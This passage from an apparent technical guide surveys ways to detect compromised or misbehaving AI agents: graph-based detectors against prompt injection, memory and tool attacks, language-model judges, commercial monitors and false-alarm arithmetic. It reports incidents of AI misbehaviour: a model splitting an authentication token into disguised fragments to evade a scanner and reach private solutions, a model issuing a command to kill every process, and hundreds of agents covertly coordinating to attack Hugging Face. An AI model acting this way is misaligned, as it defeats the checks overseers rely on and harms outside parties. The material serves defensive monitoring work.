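Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on groups driven by GPT-4o-mini and tested it on five underlying models. Against prompt injection on common-sense questions, it lowered the attack success rate after three rounds by an average of 18 percentage points in chains and trees and 25 points in stars and random layouts. For DeepSeek-V3 in a star, the rate was 74% without the detector and 29% with it. A detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked in larger groups, reducing the rate from 51% to 12% in a group of 65.

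With one underlying model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, the defence made tool attacks more successful. The attack success rate rose in all four layouts, for example from 21% to 29% in the chain. The detector had been trained on another model's text, so it may have cut off honest agents that would have argued against the attack. A team that switches its underlying model should therefore retest the detector before letting it cut edges.

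The need for labelled examples is the larger obstacle. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on memory attacks. G-Safeguard's AUROC averaged 0.61 over the four layouts, compared with 0.95 in the paper's main test on memory attacks, for which it had apparently been trained on labelled memory attacks.

### Learning from normal groups only

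BlindGuard needs only records of groups in which nothing went wrong. It turns each agent's reply into an embedding xᵢ, then joins that embedding with an average of the neighbours' embeddings and the average of the whole group's. For agent D in the example, the three lists are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.25). A small neural network converts the combined list into a representation zᵢ.

Since the training data contain no attacks, BlindGuard makes artificial ones by damaging the embeddings of randomly chosen agents:

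x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + α ‖xᵢ‖ u.

Here u is a random unit vector, and α = 0.8 sets the amount of damage. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given embedding, so the damaged embedding has a similarity of about 1/√(1 + 0.8²) = 0.78 to the original. Training pulls the representations of normal agents together and pushes those of damaged agents away from them. After training, BlindGuard applies the disagreement score above, with zᵢ in place of xᵢ, and cuts off the three agents with the highest scores.

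The method transfers to some extent to real attacks, even though they don't push an opinion in a random direction. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, averaged over the four layouts. G-Safeguard was trained on labelled attacks, so Miao and colleagues treat it as an upper bound.

| Attack | AUROC: G-Safeguard | AUROC: BlindGuard | AUROC: DOMINANT | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: G-Safeguard | Attack success: BlindGuard |
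|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common sense | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 42% | 19% | 25% |
| Prompt injection, exam questions | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 38% | 18% | 22% |
| Prompt injection, mathematics | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| Tool attack | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 44% | 7% | 15% |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 23% | 4% | 8% |
| Memory attack, common sense | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 25% | 5% | 8% |

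DOMINANT matches BlindGuard on mathematics and tool attacks but does worse than guessing on common-sense questions, where its AUROC is below 0.5. This means it usually rebuilt the compromised agents more accurately than the honest ones. That could happen if the three attackers all repeated the same wrong answer in similar words while the honest agents each explained themselves differently.

Much of BlindGuard's performance comes from the disagreement score itself. When Miao and colleagues applied the score to the original embeddings without training, the average AUROC on common-sense questions was 0.70 for prompt injection and 0.73 for memory attacks. Training raised these to 0.79 and 0.75. The shop could build the untrained version in an afternoon, and should start with it to measure how much a trained network adds.

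BlindGuard's AUROC also varied with the layout, and was highest in the star for five of the six attacks. In one star run, it cut off the central agent by mistake, which stopped the attack from spreading because every message between the outer agents had to pass through the centre. A low attack success rate therefore does not prove that the detector found the right agents.

A weaker underlying model made the group easier to attack, although BlindGuard's AUROC stayed about the same. For Qwen3-8B in a random layout, the success rate of prompt injection on common-sense questions was 75% without a defence, 46% with BlindGuard and 21% with G-Safeguard. For GPT-4o-mini in the same layout, the figures were 42%, 30% and 19%. BlindGuard lowered the rate by more percentage points with Qwen3-8B, the weaker model, but more attacks still succeeded than with GPT-4o-mini.

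The tests also gave BlindGuard the number of attackers, which no operator knows. Exactly three agents were compromised and BlindGuard always flagged three, so for each attacker it missed, it removed an honest agent's edges instead. If Miao and colleagues computed the AUROC from these flags, as their description suggests, a value of 0.79 in a group of eight means that BlindGuard cut off an average of about 2.2 of the 3 attackers and 0.8 of the 5 honest agents, a false-alarm rate of about 16%. In a group of eight without attackers, the same rule cuts off three honest agents every time.

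A fixed threshold removes the need to know the number of attackers. Results were similar in most of the eight settings tested, but the success rate of memory attacks rose from 9% to 16% in the star layout and to 15% in the random layout.

Cutting edges had little effect on accuracy when there was no attack. On one set of questions, accuracy stayed at 90% in three layouts and fell to 88% in the random one. On a second set, it stayed at 100%. But each agent could answer these questions alone. If the shop had one agent that looked up accounts and another that issued refunds, cutting off the first would stop the work.

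### Checking a message before delivery

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard act only after an agent has written something. By then, a compromised agent may already have called a tool and leaked data, which cutting its edges can't undo. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking each message before it reaches its recipient.

SAIGuard represents each agent by an embedding of its role, memory, tools and history, and adds the embedding of the incoming message to that of the recipient. It then runs a graph neural network over the group, in which each layer roughly approximates one round of conversation, to estimate how the message would change every agent's state and the state of the group. A decoder trained only on harmless runs then reconstructs these states. A large reconstruction error means that the message would have effects unlike those seen in training.

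This borrows DOMINANT's idea of reconstruction error but sets the threshold from past runs:

τ = m + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD.

Here m is the median error in harmless runs, and MAD is the median distance of those errors from m. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. If m is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.02, the threshold is 0.19. SAIGuard flags a message if the error for any agent or for the whole group exceeds its threshold. It blocks a suspicious message from outside, and if someone has altered a message between two honest agents, it asks the sender to write it again, so no agent has to be removed from the group.

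Shi and colleagues set the thresholds on the same runs they used to train the decoder. A network usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data, so the false-alarm rate may be higher than expected in use.

The SAIGuard paper compares SAIGuard with six earlier methods, including XG-Guard, which also analyses individual words. The table shows averages for five of the six methods across four kinds of attack and four layouts. The fourth attack, communication hijacking, alters messages in transit between agents.

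| Method | Task accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.8% | 34.6% |
| DOMINANT | 68.0% | 30.7% |
| TAM | 70.4% | 27.3% |
| BlindGuard | 76.1% | 20.3% |
| G-Safeguard | 79.5% | 17.4% |
| XG-Guard | 80.1% | 16.5% |
| SAIGuard | 89.8% | 5.4% |

TAM measures how well an agent matches its neighbours. Every method raised accuracy, so under attack the benefit of cutting off agents outweighed the loss of their contributions. SAIGuard's advantage was mainly against memory and tool attacks. Memory attacks succeeded 3.4% of the time against SAIGuard and 39.0% against XG-Guard, while tool attacks succeeded 9.6% and 17.5% of the time. The rates for prompt injection were close, at 8.5% and 9.1%.

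Part of the advantage probably comes from how the experiment repairs the group. When SAIGuard detects a malicious prompt, the experiment replaces it with a harmless one, making the compromised agent honest again. The group passes a question if at least half of its agents answer correctly. If agents whose edges were removed by the older methods still count towards the group's size, those methods need 4 of the 5 honest agents to be right, while SAIGuard needs 4 of 8. If each agent is independently right 80% of the time, this difference alone would raise accuracy from 74% to 99%. A fairer test would use the same repair for every method.

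Simulating the conversation also adds only a little accuracy. On memory attacks, SAIGuard detected malicious messages with an F1 of 98.7% with the simulation and 96.0% without it.

Results from different papers can't be compared directly, even for the same method. The attack success rate against BlindGuard on PoisonRAG, with GPT-4o-mini, is 8% in BlindGuard's own paper and 40% in the SAIGuard paper. Without a defence, the rates are 23% and 51%, so the papers must use different attacks or count successes differently. Four researchers worked on both papers, and an independent comparison would be more informative than either.

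### When most of the group misbehaves

The disagreement score relies on compromised agents being a minority. Suppose m of N agents are compromised and hold one opinion, the others hold another, and the similarity between the two opinions is c. An honest agent then scores −[(N − m) + mc]/N and a compromised one −[m + (N − m)c]/N. The gap between them is

s(compromised) − s(honest) = (N − 2m)(1 − c)/N.

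The gap shrinks with each additional compromised agent, reaches zero when half the group is compromised, and is negative beyond that. In the shop's group, with c = 0, the gap is 0.5 when only D is compromised, 0 when C and D are, and −0.5 when B, C and D are. In the last case, the detector cuts off A, the only honest agent left. The crude reconstruction network fails in the same way because the group average moves with the majority.

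Software often has a built-in assumption that anomalous agents are a minority. In PyGOD, a library for detecting anomalies in graphs, the implementation of *DOMINANT* has a default contamination setting of 0.1, meaning that a tenth of the nodes are assumed to be anomalous. The compromised agents are also a minority in the standard test, at three out of eight.

An attack that begins with a minority can still spread. In the DeepSeek-V3 star, the share of agents behaving maliciously or answering incorrectly rose from 25% to 74% after three undefended rounds. Comparison with peers therefore works best in the first round, before the others have read the attackers' messages. The formula also assumes that honest agents agree and that the attacker's opinion is noticeably different. As c approaches 1, the gap vanishes even if only one agent is compromised. Miao and colleagues tested a mild version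 of this by giving attackers the correct answer and telling them to imitate its reasoning while defending a wrong one. BlindGuard's average AUROC stayed at 0.79, but an attacker who knew the detector well might evade it more successfully.

An incident in July 2026 showed that a majority of agents can also misbehave outside a laboratory exercise of this kind. Agents in a security evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI to prepare the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) for METR, a research organisation that studies the risks of AI. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently found a way to communicate, and that around 700 of them took part in the activity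 against Hugging Face.

With N = 1,200 and m = 700, the gap in the formula is −(1 − c)/6. A detector that only compared these agents with each other would have treated joining in as normal and given higher scores to the 500 or so that didn't. Actual scores would have been messier because the real agents would not have formed two uniform groups, but the detector would still have had no honest majority to compare them with.

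A baseline from earlier, properly isolated runs would not have had this problem. Isolated agents send each other no messages, so every message would depart from the baseline, however many the agents sent. SentinelAgent's comparison of permitted and actual interactions would also have worked, because the permitted graph would have had no edges between the agents. Both checks work only if the log covers the channel the agents used.

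### Honest dissent

Even when most of the group is honest, the agent that disagrees may be right. Suppose a customer falsely claims that his parcel never came. Three agents believe him, while the fourth checks the delivery record and finds his signature. The fourth agent gets the highest disagreement score. If the detector cuts that agent's edges, the other three never learn about the signature, and the shop pays the claim.

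Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard made errors of this kind on a probability question about a pupil's homework. It flagged some harmless agents that introduced an extra assumption or set out the calculation in an unusual format. It missed malicious agents that stayed on the subject and added reasonable-sounding doubts, for example that a substitute teacher might collect the homework anyway.

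False alarms are even more likely when the agents have different roles. A fraud checker writes about signatures and delivery records while the other agents write about refunds, so it will look like an outlier in every session. The shop should compare it with other fraud checkers, or with its own past behaviour.

The past helps with dissent in general. For each role and type of ticket, the shop can store μ, the average embedding of opinions from sessions that it has checked, and compute a second score,

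b(i) = 1 − sim(xᵢ, μ).

If μ is (1, 0) in the four-agent example, an honest agent scores 0 and a compromised one scores 1, whether one or all four agents are compromised. The two scores together are more informative than either alone.

| | Close to past opinions | Far from past opinions |
|---|---|---|
| **Close to the group** | Nothing unusual | A new kind of dispute, a software update, or misconduct by most of the group |
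| **Far from the group** | Ordinary dissent, or a sound agent in a compromised group | A compromised agent, or a rare but correct objection |

The baseline can also record how often agents disagree. If the fraud checker objected in 10% of past disputes, an objection carries 3.3 bits of surprise, below the 5-bit threshold that the shop used for single steps. If it suddenly objects to half of refunds, the change is worth investigating, even if each objection looks normal.

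Like any baseline, this one may contain earlier misconduct. It also needs updating when the shop changes its refund policy, or every agent that follows the new policy will look compromised. It can't distinguish between the two possibilities in the bottom right-hand cell. Until someone has read what the agent wrote and checked it against the delivery record, it is safer to hold the refund than to cut the agent off.

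## Having a language model examine suspicious sessions

A language-model judge can read what an agent wrote and compare it with other records in seconds, while a person needs several minutes. But having the judge read every session costs money and produces many false alarms. The shop can reduce both by running a cheap statistical detector on all sessions and giving the judge only the ones the detector flags.

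### What the judge adds to a score

The Markov chain scored both the accountant's yearly export and the thief's export at 7.6 bits, because it measures only how rare a step is, not whether anybody authorised it. Recording who filed the ticket would separate these two sessions, but someone has to think of each field in advance, and the next pair of sessions may differ in some other way.

A judge can read the facts that distinguish the two sessions without a separate field for each.

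| The judge reads | Accountant's session | Thief's session |
|---|---|---|
| **Request** | The accountant asks for all customer records for the auditors | A customer complains about a late parcel, and the text tells the agent to export all records |
| **Agent's role** | Answers tickets from customers and staff | The same |
| **Policy** | Only the accounts department may request a full export | The same |
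| **Content** | The agent saves the file in the audit folder | The agent emails the file to an unknown address |

The shop has to supply the role and the policy, because the model can't infer who may request an export. The model also needs a description of what normally happens at this shop. Without one, it can mistake routine activity for an attack, as Zheng and colleagues found when they examined published reports from OCR-APT, a system in which a language model interprets suspicious parts of a provenance graph. That model had no description of the computer's normal activity. It interpreted `vmstat`, a standard monitoring tool, as internal reconnaissance by an attacker, and a scheduled package backup as an attempt to gain privileges and stay on the machine.

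The ANCHOR system gives its language-model judge records of how processes on the monitored computer normally interact, along with rules about high-risk file access. The judge labels each piece of evidence likely benign, suspicious or highly suspicious. For a suspicious piece, ANCHOR looks up the normal behaviour of every process, file and network address involved. If any of them has no record, ANCHOR raises the label to highly suspicious. Otherwise, the judge reads the records and decides again. In one dataset, the judge first labelled `vmstat` suspicious, then cleared it after reading its record.

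That dataset's attack had 16 known indicators, such as malicious files and addresses. The judge's report covered 7 of them when the judge was given only the flagged evidence, and 14 when it was also given records of normal interactions and a running summary of confirmed findings. The normal records brought the largest single gain. The rule about missing records probably has a drawback, since newly installed software has no record either. It would similarly help to give a judge at the shop records showing that 5 in 1,000 account lookups lead to an export, and that all of those exports came from the accountant's tickets.

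### What two stages cost and what they miss

If the shop has N sessions a day, the statistical detector costs c₁ per session and flags a share q of them, and the judge costs c₂ per session it reads, the daily cost is

C = N(c₁ + q c₂).

The following numbers are all assumed. The shop has 10,000 sessions a day, and something goes wrong in 500 of them. The detector costs $0.00001 per session. As in the earlier example of 1,000 sessions, it flags 9% of sessions, including 80% of the bad ones, so it flags 400 bad and 500 harmless sessions a day. For each flagged session, the judge reads 6,000 tokens at $1 per million and writes 300 tokens at $5 per million, which costs $0.0075. It correctly flags 90% of the bad sessions it reads and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

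| | Judge reads every session | Judge reads flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Sessions read** | 10,000 | 900 |
| **Daily cost** | $75.00 | $6.85 |
| **Bad sessions found** | 450 of 500 | 360 of 500 |
| **False alarms** | 950 | 50 |
| **Precision** | 32% | 88% |

Using two stages saves about $68 a day, but the reduction in false alarms is worth more. If a person needs five minutes to check each one, 900 fewer false alarms save 75 hours of work a day. The table's figure of 50 false alarms is probably too low, however, because the harmless sessions that reach the judge are the strange ones, and it may misjudge those more often than ordinary sessions. If it wrongly flagged 40% of them, there would be 200 false alarms and precision would be 64%.

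Having the judge read only the sessions that the detector flags lowers recall. If r₁ is the detector's recall and r₂ is the judge's recall on the bad sessions that reach it, the recall of the whole system is r₁r₂, or 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 here. The detector misses 100 of the 500 bad sessions, so even a perfect judge couldn't raise recall above 80%.

The same thing happened in ANCHOR's tests. Across six datasets, the statistical stage selected 84 of 1,254 time windows for the judge, including 48 of the 51 that contained an attack. The three it missed came from one dataset. In two of them, the attackers exploited the machine again and installed malicious programs, but the processes and files had changed, so nothing linked these windows to the rest of the attack. Although the judge never saw the three windows, it still recovered all 7 of that dataset's known indicators when it ran on DeepSeek V4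 Flash, because the attack had left evidence in other windows, but a four-call attack on the support agent may leave no other evidence.

Zheng and colleagues report that investigating a full day of activity with DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.67 on one dataset and $1.31 on another. OCR-APT cost less than a cent on each because it gives its model much less context.

The shop can partly make up for the sessions its detector misses. It could send every session containing an export to the judge, whatever its score. If 0.5% of sessions contain one, this would add at most 50 readings a day, at a cost of $0.38. It could also send a random 1% of the unflagged sessions. Under the assumptions above, this sample of 91 sessions would cost $0.68 to read and include an average of one bad session, but the judge would also raise about nine false alarms. After a month of checking the results, the shop would have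 a rough estimate of how much the detector misses.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google offers a commercial system of this design for agents that run on its own cloud. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* lists three layers:

- Statistical methods and small machine-learning models look for outliers and reduce the amount of ordinary traffic that goes on to further analysis.
- A second layer evaluates the flagged sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language.
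- A third layer examines individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

A language model does the reasoning in the second layer of Google's agent security system, and the third layer is for cases that need a closer look, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*.

The system works only with agents that run on Google's Agent Runtime and use version 1.2 or later of the company's Agent Development Kit for Python. The agents must send OpenTelemetry traces and logs that include the text of prompts and responses, which is optional in OpenTelemetry. The customer must store these logs in Google's US multi-region, so a shop in Europe would have to keep its customers' complaints in the US. Google doesn't analyse an agent's logs, or charge for doing so, until the customer enables the service for that agent.

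Of the five risks that Google Cloud lists, all except resource exhaustion come from a catalogue of threats to agents by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security.

| Risk | Google's examples | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool misuse** | Dangerous chains of tools, altered parameters, indirect prompt injection | A planted instruction leads the agent to export records |
| **Identity and privilege abuse** | Forged personas, misuse of delegated trust | A thief poses as the accountant |
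| **Cascading failures** | Endless loops, repeated retries, spreading faults | The agent retries a failed refund all night |
| **Rogue agents** | Abandoning the assigned role, bypassing guardrails | The agent refunds customers who only asked a question |
| **Resource exhaustion** | Excessive use of computing power, tokens or bandwidth | The agent looks up four hundred accounts for one ticket |

Help Net Security gives the example of an inventory agent. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling its `list_inventory` tool with a new starting position until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. Nothing fails, and the agent may not break any explicit rule. The statistical layer flags the session for the number and repetition of its calls. The language model then reads the exchange and identifies it as systematic scraping, or bulk copying. The resulting finding is resource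 exhaustion, with critical severity and a probability of 95%. It includes recommended measures, such as limiting how often that user can call the tool.

The example doesn't show how the system would treat a wholesale buyer who has permission to download the catalogue, and whose session could look the same. The judge would need the shop's policy on bulk access to tell them apart. Achuth Narayan Rajagopal, a Google engineer, told Help Net Security that Google is working on letting customers define anomalies for their own business, using natural language and fixed rules, and test these definitions on past traffic.

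The 95% is the system's own estimate. Google Cloud defines the confidence score as the likelihood, from 0 to 1, that a session contains a true anomaly. To test the scores' accuracy, someone would have to collect many findings scored at about 0.95 and check whether about 95% of them were real. Google's documentation reports no such check, nor any precision, recall or false-alarm rate. The system was in private preview in September 2026, with access by request, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* have no entry for it between 9 September and 21 October.

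The analysis runs outside the agent's process, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it also can't stop the action it is analysing. An application can fetch the findings and block later tool calls if the severity and probability exceed limits its developers have set. This could interrupt the scraping of a large catalogue, but it would probably come too late for session B, in which the agent sent a single email to an address from the ticket. The statistical layer might not flag that session, because the agent made its usual calls.

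### Training a judge to find the faulty step

Developers can train a model specifically to judge sessions rather than prompt a general model to do it. *TrajAD* trains Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to classify a session as normal or anomalous and identify the first faulty step.

They started with 37,625 successful runs from AgentBank, a collection that covers mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and embodied AI, where an agent acts in a physical or simulated space. An automatic check of the reasoning left 34,436 runs. The researchers then damaged a step in each run and had a strong language model continue from there. They used three kinds of damage:

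- The agent fails the task through bad reasoning or a wrong action, as when the support agent refunds the wrong account.
- The agent finishes the task but takes unnecessary steps, such as looking up the same account three times.
- The agent carries on although the task is impossible or already finished, such as when it issues a refund after the customer has withdrawn her complaint.

This produced 31,742 anomalous runs, which the researchers paired with the originals for a total of 63,484 runs across 13 tasks. The runs didn't need manual labelling, because the researchers knew which step they had damaged. People who checked 500 of the runs agreed with the labelled type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and with the labelled step in 94.5%.

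The researchers kept 10% of the data for testing and compared their judge with four general models that received instructions but no examples.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct step and description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
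| Qwen3-4B, trained | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |

(F1 is the average for the normal and the anomalous class.) For the last column, a model had to name the exact step and describe the error in words that somewhat resembled the labelled error. The researchers required the description because models could reach about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often by guessing. Training helped far more with locating errors than with detecting them, but the trained judge still failed the location test almost half the time. An investigator who looked only at the step it named would often miss the error.

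The paper concludes that general models fail to locate errors regardless of scale, but none of the general models in this comparison had more than 8 billion parameters. A much larger model given the shop's policy and a few examples might do better.

The trained judge may also have learned to recognise some anomalies by their writing style. A language model wrote the rest of each anomalous run after the damaged step, while the normal runs came unchanged from AgentBank.

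This would also affect the test on an unfamiliar kind of task. A model trained on the other four areas and tested on embodied AI had an F1 of 83.1%, almost as high as the 83.8% with training on all five. The score for locating errors fell more, from 52.5% to 38.3%, but was still well above the untrained model's 11.5%. If the shop trained a judge on public data, it could expect the judge's verdicts to transfer better than the step numbers it gives for errors.

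More training data didn't always help. With 50,000 examples, F1 was 85.3% and the location score was 61.0%, both higher than with the full set. A trained version of the larger Qwen3-8B had an F1 of only 79.0%.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate. The rate would be about 17% if precision and recall refer to anomalous runs and half the test runs were anomalous, although the reported F1 doesn't quite fit those assumptions. At that rate, the shop's 9,500 harmless sessions would produce about 1,600 false alarms a day, so even a trained judge would need a detector to filter sessions first. The judge was also trained on procedural errors rather than company policy, so it would have no basis for telling the accountant from the thief.

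*TrajAD* proposes running the judge at regular intervals while the agent works. If the judge finds an anomaly, the agent returns to the point before the faulty step and tries again. This would work for a draft reply, but the agent can't take back an email it has already sent. The experiments tested whether the judge could detect anomalies and identify the faulty step, but not whether returning to an earlier step helped agents finish their tasks.

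### OpenAI's monitor for long sessions

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case in which the harm lay in the sequence of actions. OpenAI had asked an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, to solve a problem. The model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and tried to get them from the evaluation server. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a code that grants access. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the complete token.

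Each step could look acceptable by itself, but the model wrote, in its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner. A judge that read the whole log would have had direct evidence of what the model was doing.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole session as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Google's system leaves the blocking of later steps to the application. OpenAI doesn't disclose what kind of model the monitor uses, or whether a detector that needs less compute selects sessions for it.

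OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end on a machine, but the command happened to time out before it ran, which may partly explain the low rating.

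The post doesn't give the number of sessions, the recall or the false-alarm rate. The model also didn't necessarily repeat the same misbehaviour in each replay, so comparisons with the original runs are less exact. OpenAI describes the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms evidently mattered. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access.

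### Long logs and inconsistent verdicts

An agent that works for days can produce a log too long for a judge to read at once. Google Cloud lists a limit of 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 4 Argon, for example, which is enough for about 2,100 tool calls at 500 tokens each. Even if the log fits, the judge might lose track of the user's original restrictions by the time it reaches the step that breaks them. OpenAI found a similar problem in its models, which became worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

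ANCHOR divides the evidence into fragments, each centred on one process, and keeps a running summary for later judgments. The summary includes only evidence that the judge found highly suspicious. This prevents an early mistake from influencing everything that follows, but it also means that several mildly suspicious fragments are never considered together. For example, if the two halves of OpenAI's token were in separate fragments, a judge might dismiss both. The shop's sessions are short enough to judge whole. For a longer session, the shop should at least repeat the original request and the policy with every fragment.

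Verdicts can also depend on which model is used. On the dataset with 16 indicators, OCR-APT's reports covered 7 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 11 with GPT-4o-mini. ANCHOR covered 14 with either model, but on another dataset it covered 7 of 7 with DeepSeek and 6 of 7 with GPT-4o-mini. The shop should retest its judge whenever it changes the model.

Even the same model may give different verdicts on the same log, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *TrajAD* didn't test for this, but the shop can do so by having its judge read each of a few hundred reviewed sessions several times. Suppose the judge flags a borderline session with probability p. Two independent readings then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 48% if p is 0.6. A majority vote of three readings flags the session with probability

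p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p is 0.9, the vote raises the chance of a flag to 97%, but if p is 0.6, the chance only rises to 65%. Voting makes the results more consistent in fairly clear cases but does little for borderline ones, and it triples the cost. It also can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, such as treating all exports as theft because it has no information about the auditors. Voting is also not a reliable defence when an attacker puts text addressed to the judge in the log, a risk that Zheng and colleagues exclude by assumption.

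## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping false alarms manageable

When harmful sessions are much rarer than harmless ones, almost all of a detector's alerts can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. The shop therefore can't choose a threshold from recall and the false-alarm rate alone. It also needs to estimate how many sessions are harmful and know how many alerts its staff can read in a day.

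### Why rare harm means mostly false alarms

Let π be the share of sessions that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Out of N sessions, Nπ are harmful, and the detector flags Nπr of them. The remaining N(1 − π) are harmless, and it flags N(1 − π)f of those. N cancels out, which leaves

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

In the earlier examples, something went wrong in 5% of the shop's sessions, but that included ordinary mistakes, and attacks are probably far rarer. Suppose the shop grows to 100,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and its detector has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On an average day the detector flags 9.5 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so precision is 0.9%. At five minutes per alert, the shop would need more than ten full-time reviewers.

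Solving the formula for f gives the false-alarm rate that a desired precision P requires:

f = πr(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P).

For a precision of 50%, f has to fall to about 0.01%, or one false alarm in 10,000 harmless sessions. The table shows precision for other combinations, with recall fixed at 95%.

| Share of sessions that are harmful | False-alarm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |
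| 1% | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 49% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 9% | 49% |

About half the alarms are correct when the false-alarm rate equals the share of harmful sessions. Raising recall hardly improves precision. If the shop's detector caught all 10 harmful sessions, precision would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) uses the example of a small computer installation with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, two-thirds of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught only 70% of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% would be real. The published false-alarm rates he classed as anomaly detection were all at least ten times the 0.001% he required.

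Axelsson also asked how many false alarms people will tolerate. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He concluded that most operators would have lost faith in a detector by the time half its alarms were false. His conclusion rests on evidence from other fields, but if it is even roughly right, a precision of 0.9% is far too low when a person has to read the alarms.

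### The same calculation for a published detector

TraceAegis did best on the clinic agent with DeepSeek-V3, where the figures that Liu and colleagues report imply about 10 false alarms in 300 benign sessions, or 3.3%. In a company with 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of them harmful, the same detector would raise about 3,300 false alarms a day and catch 9 or 10 harmful sessions. Its precision would fall from 96.7% to 0.3% because only one session in 10,000 would be harmful, compared with half in the test.

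A test of this size also can't show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough. Even if TraceAegis had raised no false alarms in 300 benign sessions, its true rate could plausibly have been as high as 1%. The shop would have to run about 30,000 benign sessions without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%.

Other papers use similar test sets. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and that none of the evaluations varied this share. Precision also depends on which harmless sessions are in the test. When 2% of sessions contained attacks, one detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the proportion of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. An organisation whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work can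 expect precision near the lower end.

The false-alarm rate also has to be measured in the unit the review team counts, such as sessions. If a detector scores single tool calls and wrongly flags 1% of them, a harmless session of four calls has a 4% chance of raising at least one alarm, assuming the errors are independent. For a session of fifty calls, the chance is 39%. A vendor's per-event rate can therefore be much lower than the per-session rate reviewers will see.

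### What companies have seen in practice

Snowflake, which sells a cloud data platform, reviewed 610 internal agent sessions that its detector had flagged. The detector looks for users who direct an agent towards a cyberattack or other unauthorised activity.

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Reviewers needed more context | 26 | 4.3% |
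| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if every candidate and every unresolved case were real, precision would be only 8%. Most false alarms came from work that uses the same steps as an attack, such as checking permissions, reviewing defences or troubleshooting a system. The reviewers told such work apart from attacks by reading the original request, the authorisation and the outcome. Snowflake found that neither the mechanics of an action nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for that context.

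These are a vendor's data about its own product, though they are hardly flattering. Because the detector selected the sessions, Snowflake doesn't claim that the data represent accuracy in production. The company reports no recall, and it doesn't say how many sessions the detector scanned, so outsiders can't calculate a false-alarm rate.

Another version of Snowflake's announcement describes a two-stage detector. A small model screens every session, and a larger model then reads the flagged ones with added information about roles and permissions. In about 12,000 sessions from engineering staff, this system flagged three people. One alert was correct because an agent had ended a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two people were doing ordinary development that looked like network mapping. One correct alert in three is much better than 21 in 610, but the first figure is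 for people and the second is for sessions, and three alerts are too few for a reliable rate. Snowflake says the system now reads about 18,000 sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2%, or at most about 36. It doesn't say how many of those alerts are correct.

AI agents can also set off alarms written for human attackers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) counted the Windows computers on which a coding agent triggered such rules during one week of June 2026. Rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of the blocked activity, and rules against running suspicious code for another 28.8%.

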